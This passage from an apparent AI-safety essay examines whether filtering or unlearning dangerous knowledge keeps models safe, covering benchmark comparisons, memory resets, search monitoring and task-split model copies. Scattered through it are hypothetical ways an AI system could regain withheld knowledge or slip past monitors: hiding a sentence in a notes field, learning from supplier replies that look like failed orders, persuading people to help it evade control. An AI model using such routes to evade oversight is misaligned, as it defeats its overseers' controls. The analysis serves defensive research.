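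Apart from SecureBio's contribution, all of this is self-reported. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison underestimates how dangerous other open models could become, because they gave those models no such training or tools.

The experiment shows much less about the value of filtering. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini after training both not to refuse. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models scored about the same on biology and on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains, and suggest that attackers might likewise gain little from further pretraining on biology. A simpler explanation is that halving the data does little, since a fact that would have appeared forty times still appears twenty times. The comparison also tests only the halving, not the filter for hazardous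 material.

Including the browser makes sense for estimating danger, because a real attacker would have one. But a model that can browse may find online what the filter removed. To judge the filter, a tester would need to compare the fine-tuned model without a browser against an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data and given the same fine-tuning.

A more recent case is Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons and credits them to pretraining data filtering, along with safety training and system-level guardrails. However, the model's knowledge of biology is much like that of its competitors. The table gives scores from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, in per cent.

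| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, practical | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Virology, practical | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Human pathogens, practical | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |

Meta used a version of the model without refusals for the WMDP test, so the 88.4 per cent score reflects what the model knows. The model scored well above human experts on the three practical tests. Meta rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and says that refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The filter alone did not reduce the risk to that level. Muse Spark might have scored higher without the filter, but Meta does not compare it with an unfiltered version. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users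 could not access the weights.

Anthropic did make the missing comparison, at a smaller scale. It used a classifier to remove potentially harmful documents and pretrained models from scratch on what was left. At a medium model size, filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Measured above guessing, the reduction is

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

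so two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Scores on MMLU, code and prose showed no significant drop. This is a modest but clean result, because the data were the intended difference between the models.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after the company fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests. In these tests, the models gave no help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models already gave. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release. The company does not rely on filtering and treats pretraining data curation as a research question. It argues that withholding biological knowledge is plausible because much of it rests on particular experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, but concedes that a capable model might infer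 what the filter removed.

Outside researchers have tested filtering in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary language, whose developers excluded data on dangerous pathogens. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* summarises the work, by researchers at Scale, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The result doesn't transfer directly to text models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model lacks the knowledge its developers filtered out of the training data.

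Bengio and colleagues call filtering promising and cite evidence that it may prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than unlearning does. But they consider the safeguards for such models immature overall. They also doubt that developers can find every harmful document, and note that removing a capability can lose a developer business, since the coding skill that helps attackers also helps ordinary programmers.

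The same review reports that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspected much the same.

### Erase, monitor, reset

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one way developers can plan for erased knowledge to return. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In this plan, developers first erase dangerous facts by filtering the training data or by unlearning. They then repeatedly fine-tune the model on related questions and answers to check whether it has relearned the facts. If it has, they reset its memory or erase the facts again.

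Clymer and colleagues rate how practical each argument is, how much confidence it could give at best, and how well it would hold for very powerful systems. They rate the maximum strength of the erasure argument as moderate in their summary box, but as weak to moderate in the text below it. The lower rating fits their reasoning better, because many ways of evading control need no special facts. A system might persuade people to help it, for example, and removing that skill might damage its reasoning in general. They therefore say that erasure must be combined with other arguments. They rate how well the argument would hold for very powerful systems as strong, because some plans require particular facts however capable the system is. Attacking a server, for example, may require knowing something about its operating system.

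The plan would fail at the first check if it started from an unlearned model, because fine-tuning on related questions would bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger's held-out test, which is similar, brought back most of the pretrained facts. Unlearning the knowledge again by the same method would probably fail the same way. The plan therefore needs a filtered model, which doesn't yet seem to exist for economics and law.

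To test a deployed filtered model, the tester needs to compare it with a copy from before deployment that gets the same fine-tuning. If the deployed model learns more from the fine-tuning than the copy does, its weights have probably gained relevant knowledge since deployment.

But if the developer never updates the weights, there will never be a difference for the check to measure, even if the alloy designer has a notes file explaining in full how to open a bank account. The tester would instead have to question the whole system with its notes loaded and its search tool on. A system with a good search tool would then answer most factual questions correctly from the first day, so the score would be little help in judging whether anything had changed. Inspecting the saved notes and the search log would be more useful, although that no longer tests what the model knows.

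A reset works well for a notes file, since the developer can empty it. Resetting weights that the developer keeps means going back to an earlier version. Weights that anyone can download cannot be reset, because nobody can recall the copies.

Even where a reset works, its value depends on how soon the knowledge comes back. Suppose text containing a forbidden fact arrives at random, on average λ times a day, the system saves it each time, and the developer empties the memory every T days. The share of the time during which the system has the fact is

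$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If such text arrives once a day on average, a system that is reset weekly has the fact 86 per cent of the time, and one that is reset daily has it 37 per cent. Keeping that share below 5 per cent would require a reset about every two and a half hours. Resets that frequent would make a project lasting weeks very hard to continue unless someone sorted the notes and kept the results on alloys. The formula assumes that the system waits for the text to arrive, and a system that searches for it would regain the fact sooner.

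Emptying the notes after every task would avoid this problem, but the system would also lose anything useful it had recorded. As a compromise, a developer could allow only certain kinds of note, such as compositions, temperatures and test results. This seems easier than trying to recognise forbidden knowledge, but a system could still hide a sentence in a field meant for a sample's name.

### What withholding knowledge can still achieve

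Knowledge that a system has to fetch can still be harder to use than knowledge it already has. For released weights, the added difficulty is measured by how much fine-tuning text is needed to restore the knowledge, and even suppression during pretraining left that amount small. For a system that a provider runs on its own computers, the difficulty comes mainly from extra steps, each of which leaves a record.

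Suppose that opening an account to receive money takes ten facts. A model that learned them in pretraining may need no searches at all, and its operators see nothing until it acts. A model without them has to ask or look them up. If a monitor notices each search with a probability of 20 per cent, and the searches are independent, the chance that it notices at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

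If one web page contains all ten facts, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Whether withholding knowledge makes a plan visible therefore depends heavily on how scattered that knowledge is, and guides that put it all on one page are common for everyday business.

The monitor also has to distinguish suspicious searches from ordinary ones. A system that designs alloys and buys samples needs to look up delivery terms and customs forms. If it makes a hundred such searches a week and one serves some other purpose, people will soon ignore a monitor that flags them all. Searches for withheld knowledge are easiest to spot when the task doesn't require them, so a system that only runs simulations is easier to monitor than one that also places orders.

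A provider can also decide who gets the knowledge. Rathi and Radford propose a retrained version of the model for trusted users, and O'Brien and colleagues propose a private database that the provider connects when needed. Meta says it may explore tiered access to Muse Spark's capabilities for researchers. This would involve relaxing refusals rather than supplying missing knowledge.

Thinking Machines describes a longer series of stages. A limited group can first use a model through a hosted service, then the public can use it under monitoring, and the company publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. It places hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, between hosted use and publication. This is riskier than hosted use alone because customers can train the model on subjects that the developer left out. The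 provider can still monitor what customers do and withdraw access, but it can't withdraw access once the weights are public.

For economic knowledge, it may be useful to restrict access by task as well as by user. Almost anyone can read company law, so withholding it from some customers protects nobody. But the provider can withhold documents on payments from the copy of the model that designs alloys, and have a separate copy, with no say over the research, place the orders. The ordering copy would receive a list of materials and quantities, and the design copy would learn only whether the samples had arrived. If the two can exchange free text, though, the ordering copy may pass on everything the provider meant to keep from the design copy.

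The main objection to all this is that a system capable enough to pose a serious risk can also search for what it doesn't know, such as how to register a company. Shumailov and colleagues make a general version of this argument about prompts, and a search tool removes the need for a knowledgeable person to write them. OpenAI expected browsing to raise its model's biology scores for the same reason.

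The system first has to realise that companies need registering before it can look up how to do it. But dealings with other people tend to correct this kind of ignorance quickly. If the system tries to order a machine without a tax number, the supplier will write back asking for one, and the reply may explain how to get it. A few failed attempts could teach the system most of a procedure without any searching. Its operators might not recognise this as learning, because the correspondence would look like an ordinary order going wrong.

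The value of withholding knowledge therefore depends on blocking replies as well as documents, or on having them checked. A thousand copies each reading 400,000 tokens a day would take in 400 million tokens, far more than people could check, so the developer would need other models to do it. Those monitors would have to understand payments, contracts and fraud to recognise a suspicious transaction. The developer would still have to run a model with the full economic knowledge, and keep the alloy designer from questioning it.
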